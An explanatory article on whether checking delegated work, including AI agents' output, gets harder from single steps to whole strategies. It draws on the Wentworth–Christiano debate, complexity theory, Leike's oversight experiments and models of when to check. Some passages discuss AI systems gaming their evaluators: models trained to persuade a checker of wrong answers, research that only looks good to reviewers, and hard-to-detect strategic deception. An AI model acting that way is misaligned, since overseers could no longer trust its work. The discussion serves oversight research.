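# How the difficulty of checking delegated work changes from single steps to whole strategies

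## What does it mean to check work at different levels?

Anyone who delegates work has to decide whether to accept the result. Researchers call that judgement verification, or checking, and they call producing the work generation. Delegation is mostly worthwhile when verification takes less effort than generation. A shop owner who had to spend as long inspecting a website as building it would gain little from hiring a builder. Whether verification is easier may depend on how much of the work the checker examines at once. A person can delegate a line of code, a page, a whole website or the decision to have a website, and each seems to call for a different kind of checking.

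In a 2024 comment on LessWrong, a forum where researchers and amateurs discuss AI safety, a programmer doubted that either checking work or doing it is reliably easier, and gave examples from software at increasingly high levels. The comment responds to John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a post on why he and Paul Christiano, who both work on making AI systems do what people want, disagree about how easy checking is. When a colleague writes the next step of the commenter's code, the commenter is "pretty lost", and even after an explanation would probably rather have written it alone, because the step belongs to a larger plan. When the colleague builds and submits the whole feature, the commenter can usually approve it much faster than build it. The commenter often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without the full project plan, and even with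 the plan would want to run the project personally to be confident of success. A few months after release, the way people use the feature tends to show whether it paid off. The company's product direction is again hard to judge. At the highest level, the commenter would not give any AI full control of the future, because they don't trust themselves to tell a good outcome from a bad one.

So the difficulty of checking goes hard, easy, hard, easy, hard. Another forum member replied that the case was unusual and that people can mostly check a piece of work locally, without carrying out the global plan. Neither offered measurements. The first comment also uses different standards at different levels. It objects that the reviewer would have done better to do the single step themselves, while the finished feature is quick to check. The reviewer can't tell at all whether the choice of feature was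 right, and can judge the completed project only after months. The alternation might be a fact about work, or it might come from the changing standards. Telling the two apart requires fixed levels and a fixed meaning of "harder".

### One job at four levels

Suppose a bookshop with a website wants a "save for later" button, which lets a customer put a book aside without buying it.

The task hierarchy nests steps in features, features in projects, and projects in a strategy. A step is one small action, such as an edit, a command or a line of reasoning. If a bookshop is adding a button to its website that lets customers save books, one step is changing a line of code so that the site stores a saved book under the customer's account instead of in the browser. A feature is a finished piece of work with a stated purpose, small enough for one person to review as a whole. In this example, the feature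 includes the working button, a page that lists the saved books, and sensible behaviour when one of them sells out. A project is a set of features, or of studies in research, that aims at a result for users or for knowledge. The button is part of a project to redesign the online shop, which also includes a new search page and a shorter checkout. The project's owner wants fewer visitors to leave without buying. Strategy is the choice of which projects to pursue and what they are for. For the bookshop, that means the decision to sell online at all, when the same money could have paid for a second shop.

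Each level supplies the purpose for judging the level below. To judge whether the edit is correct, a checker must know that books saved on a customer's phone should also appear on their laptop, which is a decision about the button. A checker can therefore ask of any unit whether it does what its maker intended and whether that was worth doing. For the button, some clicking will mostly answer the first question, but the second requires knowledge of the redesign and the shop's customers.

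The commenter's "easy" review and "hard" choice of feature both involve judging the same feature, first on whether it works and then on whether it is worth building. Many examples of easy checking cover only the first question. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI can learn, Wei points out that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly check that the site works. The layperson's check doesn't establish whether the site was worth those years of work.

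### Pull requests, code review, AI agents and scalable oversight

Software teams have built their checking routine mainly around the feature. A developer who finishes the button opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, so that other people can read it before anyone merges it. This reading is called code review. Automated checks have usually run by then. SE-ML's *Verification-First Engineering*, a guide to software practice, lists checks by when they run. Syntax and type checks run at every edit, automated tests after the implementation, and system tests once the parts are joined. A human review comes before the merge, to look for design problems and unusual cases. A misspelt command in the bookshop's edit would fail the syntax and type checks, and a person might never see it. The list ends at the merge, so it doesn't include a check of whether the redesign sells more books.

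An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools and taking many actions of its own. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that take a goal, plan the changes, edit the files, run code and tests, and repeat until they have a solution. The bookshop's owner could ask such an agent for the button and receive one pull request that took a hundred steps to produce. The owner has to choose the level at which to check the work, either approving each action as it comes or waiting to look at the result.

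According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), approving every action interrupts long tasks and can turn automation into a stream of approval prompts. The paper also says that when people stop checking each step, someone still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without asking, and someone has to validate the result and repair any side effects afterwards. A short final report can also hide the point at which the agent took the decisive action.

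Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI on work they could not judge unaided. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains why such methods are wanted. As AI systems improve, they take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate does not rise with them. Once AI systems pass that limit, the speaker expects training on human ratings to start failing, and the hope is to use AI to help the human evaluators. This argument treats difficulty as a single scale, though a task might become harder because it is bigger or for reasons that have little to do with size.

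### Four meanings of "harder to check"

Checking can be harder because it takes more time, takes more effort relative to doing the work oneself, or has a higher miss rate, which is the share of flawed work that a checker accepts. It can also be harder because the checker may have to wait longer before anyone knows whether the work was sound.

People switch between these without noticing. One reader of Wentworth's post objected that it had replaced the claim that checking is easier than doing with the claim that checking is easy. Another complained that the comparison has "an extremely wide space of possible interpretations". The bookshop example shows how much the choice can matter. The figures below are invented and assume eight-hour working days.

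| Unit | Time to do it | Time to check it | Checking as a share of doing | Wait before the truth is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 200% | a day |
| The working button | 3 days | 1 hour | about 4% | a few weeks |
| The redesigned shop | 6 months | 2 weeks | about 8% | a year |
| The decision to sell online | 2 months of study | 1 day with the written plan | about 2% | 5 years or more |

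The edit takes longer to check than to make because the reviewer first has to learn what the developer was planning. Checking takes more time at each level up to the redesign, then less. Relative to the effort of doing the work, the edit is by far the hardest of the four to check. The wait gets longer at every level. The table can therefore support either the claim that checking gets harder with size or the claim that it gets easier, depending on the measure used.

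The table has no column for the miss rate, the share of flaws a check fails to catch. That rate has to be measured, and the checking times mean rather little without it. An owner can approve a plan for selling online in a day whether the plan is good or terrible, and a reviewer who accepts everything unread is very fast but has a miss rate of 100%. One commenter under Wentworth's post made a related point about household goods. With enough resources, an evaluator could find something to improve in any of them, so the question is how much it takes. A sensible comparison between levels would hold the miss rate fixed and compare the time and effort needed to reach it, which people rarely do.

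Two recent experiments show that the time people spend checking work can be a poor guide to how often they miss errors. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions each. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions had said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Of the 71 such cases with a usable result, participants handed in 43 with the flaw still there, a miss rate of about 61%. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where the flaw survived and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it. Judged by time alone, the flaws they missed would seem easier to check for than the ones they fixed. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer the successful checkers looked.

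The participants would have agreed with the manager, since in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. How hard a check feels is therefore a poor stand-in for any of the four meanings. This is also a reason for some caution about the LessWrong comment, which reports how checking feels to one programmer.

In the other experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record that an agent leaves of its actions on the web. Their twelve participants found errors faster with the new display, by roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent had got it right. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest gain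 in accuracy. Still, checking became easier in the first sense but stayed about as hard in the second. On the third, the researchers cite earlier work that found that when the record is cumbersome, people either check less or spend longer checking than the task would have taken them.

Extra effort by the checker often can't shorten the wait for results. A commenter on Wentworth's post listed ideas that looked good until people had built, sold and used them, including zeppelins, supersonic transport and hydrogenated vegetable oil. The faults of some took decades to appear. Even when the results arrive, they may not show whether the work was sound at every level. If the bookshop's sales fall after the redesign, the owner learns something about the redesign but almost nothing about the button. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If it fails,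 the worker who made one connector still doesn't know whether that connector was sound, because finding the faulty part would be a large and expensive project in itself.

### Three candidate patterns

The simplest possibility is that checking gets steadily harder as the unit of work gets larger. A redesign has more parts than a button and more ways for the parts to clash, its purpose is vaguer, and the wait for results is longer. But someone checking a large unit does not have to check every small unit inside it. The owner who tries out the button without reading the edit may still learn most of what matters about the edit.

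In the LessWrong commenter's pattern, difficulty alternately rises and falls from one level to the next. A plausible explanation is that a finished unit can be judged by its own standard of success, while a fragment of someone else's plan can't. The edit would then be hard to judge because only the developer knows what it is meant to achieve, and the button would be easy to judge until someone asks how it fits into the redesign. If this explanation is right, the dips in difficulty should remain when the checker uses one meaning of "harder" throughout.

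Or difficulty may depend on features of the task that are only partly related to its level. Wei lists five properties that make work easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches true quality, and solutions can be ranked. The list is about training AI, and checking many solutions at once matters less to a shop owner with one website, but none of the five properties is about size. Wei also gives an example of a short proposal that is hard to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. A task can also become easier to check without changing size, as when someone writes thorough tests for code that reviewers previously had to read line by line. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026)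 likewise lists the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome separately from complexity, which it says is often related to the number of sub-steps.

That classification proves nothing by itself, but Dissanayake and colleagues supply a little evidence. All six of their tasks called for a single function, yet participants fixed the hidden flaw 75% of the time in a billing task and 8% in another, with only about a dozen attempts per task on average. The third pattern predicts such wide differences within one level. The results don't rule out the other two patterns, because nobody in the experiment checked anything larger than a function.

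## Is checking work easier than doing it?

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, because the checker doesn't always have to retrace the steps that led to it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and sharing only the product. Finding the two primes from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. Cook suggests that unreliable AI may be tolerable wherever its users can check an answer far more easily than they could find one.

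Christiano thinks that checking is easier than doing for most of the work that people delegate. Wentworth thinks people get this impression because they mostly delegate work they can check. They therefore disagree about using AI systems for research on making AI safe. Christiano hopes that people can hand over much of this research, while Wentworth expects that they would accept bad research without noticing.

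### What complexity theory shows

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem needs, has a precise version of the claim that checking is easier than doing. It deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether 8,051 has a divisor between 2 and 90. A type of question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For 8,051, the proof is 83, which one multiplication confirms (83 × 97 = 8,051). Someone without this proof who tried the primes in order would test 22 others before reaching 83.

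The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a proof to check. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proof and work out the answer alone. Whether NP contains anything beyond P is an open problem, but most computer scientists believe it does. If they are right, a computer can quickly check a proof for some questions that it cannot quickly answer alone.

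Checking is never harder than doing the work in this setting, because a checker who can solve the problem can check an answer by solving it themselves. But a bookshop owner who can't program, and hired a developer for that reason, can't check the work this way.

NP also guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. One example can prove that code has a bug, but the claim that it has no bugs covers every possible input and may have no short proof. People who accept delegated work usually want assurance that it has no errors.

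### The program that halts

In the forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that NP is by definition a collection of problems with quick checks, so the theory shows only that checking is easier than doing when checking is easy. His counterexample is the problem of whether a computer program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running for ever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one line that prints "hello" will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

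Several readers objected that the two tasks don't match, because the maker has to produce one program they choose, while the checker has to handle any program. Checking the one-line program is trivial too. One reader offered an example they thought better, which reverses Cook's. Someone multiplies two primes and hands over the product, and the checker has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The arithmetic is the same as in Cook's example, but the maker hands over only the product. If the maker includes the two primes, the check is quick again.

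Christiano's main reply under the post relies on the customer being able to ask for work that is easier to check. He compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can easily meet the request with a twelve-inch pile. If the worker delivers 6.0000001 inches instead, the customer would need very precise instruments to check it, but they can just ask for a taller pile. Someone who wants a program that halts can likewise reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

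There is some evidence that AI systems can learn to give plainer answers. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described an experiment his team ran at the AI company OpenAI. They trained one model to solve school-level maths problems correctly and convince a small checking model that it had done so. They trained another to convince the same checker of wrong solutions. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem judged the solutions faster and more accurately. When the team trained a model only to get the right answer, people's accuracy fell. However, the plainer model solved far fewer problems than it could have, and Leike thought the team had made a mistake by having it do all its thinking in a form the small checker could follow.

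Asking for a plainer answer helps when the checker can see that the work is unclear. Wentworth replies that work can look clear and still be wrong, and that if the maker is looking for whatever will get past the checker, the checker will be confident in the very cases where the work is wrong. He adds that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

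Part of the disagreement is about what miss rate is acceptable. A check that catches half of all frauds may be enough to deter people, but it is little use if a single missed fraud is fatal.

Christiano accepts that confirming the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because the defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. He proposes that AI systems could find the flaws, since confirming a flaw is easy once someone else has found it. After looking at some entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, he thought that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they couldn't recognise even after an explanation, so not having seen any is weak evidence against them. Christiano replied that in software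 a sceptic can ask for a demonstration, since whoever claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

Leike's team at OpenAI trained a critic model to point out bugs in code. It missed far fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, although the test bugs were of the same kind as those in its training. The team then asked people to judge whether AI-written code was correct, without running it. People with the critic's help did somewhat better on average, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike summed up the result as "a resounding 'maybe'". The test used 2024 models, and he expected that a stronger critic might show a clearer effect.

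After Christiano had left the discussion, another reader pointed out that fixing every flaw an AI critic names doesn't show that none remain, even if the critic is very good. When the critic finds nothing, that is more reassuring if it usually misses few flaws, so somebody still has to measure its miss rate.

### Flaws that buyers don't know to look for

Wentworth's other argument, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, starts from things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk, refrigerator and flip-flops. He predicts that if he picked one at random and researched it at length, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't pay to avoid flaws they aren't looking for, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. For instance, a desk and screen might hold the user's neck at a slightly awkward angle. The user adjusts without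 thinking, and later has a sore neck without knowing why.

Wentworth says his claim is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because someone would have to research many products in depth. The discussion contains little evidence. One reader had looked into pens and agreed with him. Another said that reading up on popular products mostly turned up clever design choices they would never have thought of.

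Christiano did not reply under that post, but Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who shares much of his view, did. Shah said hidden flaws in a refrigerator don't bother him unless Wentworth also thinks it would be easier to make a better refrigerator from scratch than to notice them. Christiano claims only that checking is easier than doing, not that it is easy. A house full of flawed goods is compatible with that claim, because hardly anyone could build a refrigerator with less effort than it takes to inspect one. But the claim gives a buyer little assurance, since checking can take a hundredth of the effort of doing and still miss most of the flaws.

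Christiano and Wentworth had argued about one household product two years earlier. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth planned a test of a complaint about a top-rated portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows cool air into the room, which people notice, but it also draws hot air into the house from outside, which they don't think to blame on the machine. Christiano put the loss of efficiency at 25–30% when cooling from 90 to 80 degrees Fahrenheit. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth estimated that a second hose would make the machine work about twice as well, with large error bars, and would add at most $20 to the cost. But the product-testing site Wirecutter recommended a single-hose model to buyers on a budget, so its testers either missed the flaw or thought the trade-off acceptable. Even after extensive calculations and an experiment, Christiano and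 Wentworth still disagreed about how bad the flaw was. According to Shah, neither he nor Christiano thought the episode had much bearing on AI.

For AI, it matters whether the hidden flaws are the important ones. Mark Xu, who has worked with Christiano, objected that Wentworth had shown only that some properties are hard to check. Wentworth replied that one such property is enough if people can't survive without it, and suggested the absence of strategic deception by an AI system as a candidate. He also thinks people can generally delegate whatever is easy to check, so the properties they can't check become the main obstacle. On this view, each further layer of delegation makes the problem worse.

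The argument also applies to ordinary work, in a milder form. The bookshop's owner can confirm that the "save for later" button saves books. But if the button also slows the page slightly for customers with old phones, the owner may never think to check for that, and those customers will leave without explaining why.

### Can the buyer write down what counts as good?

A buyer who knew exactly what to look for could write it down in advance. For software, the most thorough way to do this is a formal specification, which states what the code should do in a language precise enough for a computer to check a proof that the code complies. In a comment under his 2024 post, Wentworth imagines getting a large chunk of code from a contractor. He argues that formally specifying what he wanted would take at least as much work as writing the code, assuming he understood what he wanted well enough to specify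 it at all. Even with a proof, he would expect a security expert to be very suspicious of its assumptions.

This seems right for a lot of commercial software, but the ratio varies widely between tasks. A specification for sorting a list needs to require only that the result is in order and contains the same items as before, so it is much shorter than a fast sorting program. The difference is even greater in mathematics. One reader of Wentworth's post would have been comfortable overseeing a team of AIs working on the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that can be written in a line or two.

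The effort of preparing a check also matters less when the check is used on many attempts. Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a maths competition, and websites with programming exercises use prepared tests to judge any solution users submit. A shop that wants one button on its site benefits less from this, though it can rerun the tests after every later change.

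A buyer also doesn't have to specify everything. The bookshop could insist on a proof that the checkout never charges a customer twice and leave the colour of the button unspecified. But people can mistake a partial check for a complete one. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants handed in most of the flawed functions without fixing them, even though the instructions warned them that the supplied checks were partial.

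For some choices, nobody can write down the test that a good answer would pass. Wentworth's example is choosing the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. He describes this as a problem outside NP because he has no idea how to write such a test. Another reader replied that it isn't a computational problem at all, so complexity classes are irrelevant. That description seems better, and it limits what either side can show with computational examples. The bookshop's owner can't learn from factoring or the halting problem whether judging a plan to sell online is easier than making one, because nobody has defined a good plan.

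### Leike's case for research

Research is a hard case for the claim that checking work is easier than doing it, since a good result is often one that nobody could have specified. Leike nevertheless thinks the claim holds for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he calls it a very general principle and lists it among five reasons for optimism.

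In his 2024 talk, Leike explains how he wants to use the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. People can already train an AI on examples of human research, but this limits the AI to roughly what humans can produce. If people can recognise better research than they can produce, they can train the AI on their judgements instead and get a more capable researcher, which then helps with the next round of evaluation. Leike admits in the same talk that researchers often have no established right answers to compare with, and that what counts as good alignment research is "a really difficult question". In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, encryption came up as a case where scrambling a message is much easier than unscrambling it without the key, and Leike responded by limiting his claim to academic research, including alignment. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but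 the talks offer little evidence for it beyond researchers' own experience.

The best-known objection is that an AI trained on reviewers' approval will learn to produce whatever reviewers approve of. Wentworth made it in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier essay by Leike. He asks readers to consider all the ten-page documents that a human evaluator would judge to be good alignment proposals. Actually being good is a further demanding condition, so only a tiny fraction of those documents must meet it. A process that selects only for looking good would almost always pick a bad one.

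Christiano replied that the same count would apply to proposals by people, yet when people try to write convincing research, the result isn't almost all persuasive rubbish. Wentworth answered that a person can see how they arrived at a proposal and can trust the process as well as the document. Christiano agreed that in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work, but he thought this would quickly reverse with longer evaluations and well-informed critics looking for holes. Neither had data on how long an evaluation needs to be, which probably depends a lot on the subject. Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years, even though mathematical arguments are unusually easy to check.

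Leike conceded more in that discussion than his talks suggest. He distinguished two claims. The first is that people can avoid accepting any bad proposal, even if they reject some good ones. He thought this was unlikely to be true, though possible for the first AI systems capable of useful alignment research. The second is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. He was fairly optimistic about this, but unlike the first claim, it sets no limit on the miss rate.

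*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* stresses that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. A manager deciding whether to delegate a particular study would therefore learn little from an average over the whole field.

### Wei's properties at four levels

Both sides agree that some work is easy to check and some isn't, so it would help to know in advance which is which. Wei's five properties are a start. He built them into what he calls verifier's law, the claim that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do the task. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He calls the relation proportional, which is loose, since he gives no unit for either quantity. The reasoning is that an AI learns by trying many solutions and finding out how good each one was, so it learns faster when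 that information is quick, plentiful and accurate. If the law holds, AI will improve fastest at work that people can already check, and human judgement will matter most for the work that people are worst at judging.

Some of Wei's examples are small tasks that are no easier to check than to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or writing a data-processing program, which a checker has to follow line by line. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write.

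Some of the properties are nonetheless likely to change with the level of the work. The table below applies them to the bookshop and adds two that matter more to a manager than to someone training an AI: how much context the judge needs and whether anyone can trace a result to its cause. The entries are predictions from the definitions and the arguments above, not measurements.

| Property | Step (one edit) | Feature (the button) | Project (the redesign) | Strategy (selling online) |
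|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Mostly, once they know the plan | Mostly, on whether it works | Partly | Often not |
| Time for one check | Seconds by machine, minutes by a person | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months | Years |
| Many attempts checked at once | Yes | Several | One or two | No |
| Check matches true quality | Closely for slips, poorly for fit with the plan | Closely for function, poorly for worth | Loosely | Very loosely |
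| Attempts easy to rank | Only with the plan | Fairly | By sales, roughly | Hardly |
| Context the judge needs | The developer's plan | The button's purpose | The customers and the budget | The whole business and its alternatives |
| Result traceable to a cause | Usually, if a test fails | Usually | Seldom, as many things changed together | Almost never |

In most rows, checking gets harder from left to right, which favours the first of the three candidate patterns, a steady increase in difficulty. The step is an exception because a person can't tell whether it was the right edit without knowing the developer's plan, whereas a customer could understand what the button is for. If context matters as much as the LessWrong programmer's experience suggests, human checkers should do best with finished features, worse with isolated steps, and worst with projects and strategies.

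That prediction could fail in several ways. Reviewers might judge steps well when they can see the plan, in which case steps are hard to check because information is missing, and their size matters little. Reviewers might also miss so many problems in finished features that features only seem easy to review because reviewing them is quick. The programmer also found a project easier to judge some months after release, which fits the table only if someone measured the result and little else changed in the meantime. If checkers' success varies more between two features than between a feature and a project, the level of the work is a poor guide to how hard it is to check.

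## Is it cheaper to check every step or only the finished result?

Checking only the finished result avoids the interruptions of approving every step, but if the result is wrong, the work on all the steps may be wasted. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this trade-off in a firm that divides a sequence of steps between a worker and an AI system.

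In the model, the worker can do a step by hand, or have the AI do it and check the output. The AI can also pass its output unchecked to its next step. A run of AI steps with one check at the end is a chain. For example, a data scientist could have an AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then read only the draft. These steps are much bigger than a single edit, but the arithmetic works for steps of any size.

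### What a chain costs

Let t be the time the worker needs to prompt the AI and check one attempt at the chain, and let q1, q2, …, qn be the AI's chances of getting each step right. If failures are independent, the whole chain comes out right with a chance of q1·q2·…·qn. The worker rejects every failed attempt and the AI starts again, so the average number of attempts is one divided by that chance. The expected cost is therefore

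t / (q1·q2·…·qn).

Adding a step to the chain doesn't add a check. It only makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

The paper illustrates this with three steps, in arbitrary units of time. The last column is t/q for each step alone.

| Step | By hand | One check | AI's chance of success | AI with its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
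| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is handled separately, the first two are cheaper by hand and the third is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 35.4. If the AI does all three as a chain, the worker checks only the third step, at a cost of 4 per attempt. The chain succeeds about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the worker checks about four attempts on average, for a total cost of 15.6. Giving the AI the second step is worthwhile even though it usually gets that step wrong, because doing it by hand would break the chain and bring back the expensive first step.

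Much of the saving comes from assuming that a 4-unit check of the third step's output will reveal any mistake in the first step, which takes 25 units to check directly. This is sometimes realistic, since a few clicks on the bookshop's "save for later" button can test code that would take much longer to read. But if the first step were working out the shop's sales tax and the third were summarizing the accounts, someone reading the summary could easily miss a wrong tax rate.

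The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, two steps each take 8 units by hand and 6 to check, and the AI gets each right 70% of the time. Alone, each would take 8.6 units with AI, so the worker does them by hand. If they are next to each other, a chain of the two takes 6 / 0.49, or about 12.2 units, which is less than the 16 they take by hand. If a step that AI does badly comes between them, the chain is no longer worth using.

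The model therefore predicts that AI steps come in runs. Demirer and colleagues looked for such runs in two collections of workflows. One lists the tasks of more than 850 US occupations, in a plausible order generated by a language model. The other contains 525 groups of business activities, in an order documented by practitioners. They used records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to identify the tasks that people already use AI for. Runs of AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than random shuffling would produce, but they also imply that most runs are a single task.

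Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. When the comparison was limited to a family of occupations or a type of activity, the difference shrank to 4–6 points, and tasks two places away made no clear difference. Demirer and colleagues present these results as associations, not causal effects. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other. The labels also don't record whether anyone checked the output between two AI tasks, so the results show that AI tasks tend to occur together, but not that people check the work only at the end.

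### Ten steps at 95% and 85% reliability

The next example isn't from the paper, and its numbers are made up. An agent does ten steps for the bookshop. The owner can check every step, which takes 2 minutes each, or check only the finished result, which takes 10 minutes. Ten steps is realistic, since 68% of deployed agents in the practitioner survey *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

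If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, checking all ten steps at two minutes each takes 10 × 2 / 0.95, or about 21 minutes including repeats. All ten steps come out right in about 60% of runs (0.95 to the tenth power), so checking only the result, at ten minutes per check, takes 10 / 0.60, or about 17 minutes. At 85% reliability, checking every step takes about 24 minutes, but only about 20% of runs are fully correct, so checking only the result takes about 51 minutes. The two methods take the same time at a reliability of about 93%, and a shop owner is unlikely to know an agent's reliability precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that.

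### If the check misses flaws

So far we have assumed that reviewers catch every failure. Suppose instead that they miss 30% of failures at both levels and never reject sound work.

With only a final check and 95% reliability, about 599 of 1,000 complete runs are sound and 401 are flawed. The owner accepts all the sound runs and 30% of the flawed ones, or about 120. So about 120 of the 719 accepted results, or 16.7%, are flawed.

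Out of 1,000 attempts at a single step, 950 are sound and 50 are flawed. Step checks accept all the sound attempts and 15 of the flawed ones, so about 98.4% of accepted steps are sound (950 out of 965). The chance that all ten accepted steps are sound is that fraction to the tenth power, or 85.5%, so 14.5% of accepted ten-step work contains at least one flawed step.

| Reliability per step | What the owner checks | Minutes, no misses | Minutes, 30% missed | Accepted work that is flawed, 30% missed |
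|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Every step | 21.1 | 20.7 | 14.5% |
| 95% | Result only | 16.7 | 13.9 | 16.7% |
| 85% | Every step | 23.5 | 22.3 | 40% |
| 85% | Result only | 50.8 | 22.8 | 55% |

At 95% reliability, checking every step takes the owner about seven minutes longer than checking only the finished result, and the work is only slightly better because a flaw has to get past just one check under either method. Step checks improve quality much only if reviewers miss fewer flaws in single steps than in the finished result. If they missed 10% of the flaws in steps, the flawed share would fall to about 5%. If they missed more than about 35%, ten step checks would let through more flawed work than one final check that misses 30%.

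The gap is wider at 85%, because most complete runs are then flawed, and each repeat gives the final reviewer another chance to accept one. Both results are poor, though. Missing 30% of flaws reduces the time for the final check from 51 minutes to 23, but only because the owner stops sooner, often with flawed work. In the paper's three-step example, a 30% miss rate likewise lowers the cost from 15.6 to 8.3, and about 47% of the accepted work is flawed.

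It isn't obvious whether reviewers miss a larger share of flaws when they check steps or finished results. A step is short, so its reviewer has less to keep in mind. But flaws are rarer in single steps. At 95% reliability, one step in twenty has a flaw, compared with two in five finished results. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare flaws. That would put step checks at a disadvantage, which would grow as agents improve and flaws become rarer.

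Checking a step on its own can also miss some mistakes. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026), which studies teams of AI agents, describes a step that was supposed to find suitable images. It returned two, as required, but neither contained the needed information, and the final answer was wrong. In a corrected run, the agent reported that no image was suitable, which broke the step's formal requirement but led to the right answer. A reviewer who compared each step with its requirement would have accepted the harmful step and rejected the helpful one. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who were shown a list of an agent's steps also missed small errors that had large effects.

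The owner could instead have a second reviewer check the result, which takes 27 minutes. If that reviewer also misses 30% of flaws, independently of the first, the flawed share at 95% reliability falls from 16.7% to about 5.7%. This seems a better use of the extra time than having the same reviewer check every step. But independence is hard to get, especially if the second reviewer is an AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that an AI checker may share the failure modes of the AI that did the work. If both reviewers miss exactly the same flaws, the flawed share stays at 16.7%.

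### Failures that are not independent

If errors are independent, the chance of a faultless run is the product of each step's chance of success, so at 99% reliability per step it falls below half at 69 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". On the survey's reading of the evidence, runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. If failures are concentrated in a few bad runs, more runs are faultless than the formula predicts, and checking only the finished result takes less time. In the extreme case, where every failure in the 85% example fell in the same 15% of runs, it would take about 12 minutes instead of 51.

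In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested independence directly by having 19 AI models carry out tasks in simulated business software, first singly and then in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single tasks and 74% of the 20-task chains, excluding chains that no model passed. Success on the 20-task chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the single-task rates, which is the rate expected if the tasks were independent. Part of this gap probably comes from the test's design, because a model could often finish a chain without doing everything in it. Successful runs of the 20-task chains took a median of only 14 calls to the software.

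Agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes, which again favours later checks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same formula, which assumes a constant chance of success at each step and no self-correction, and then reports that language models fit neither assumption. However, a model's steps can also become less accurate during a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which planting errors in a model's earlier output made its later steps less accurate. This doesn't affect the formula, since one uncorrected error already ruins the run, but it makes an agent less likely to recover unaided.

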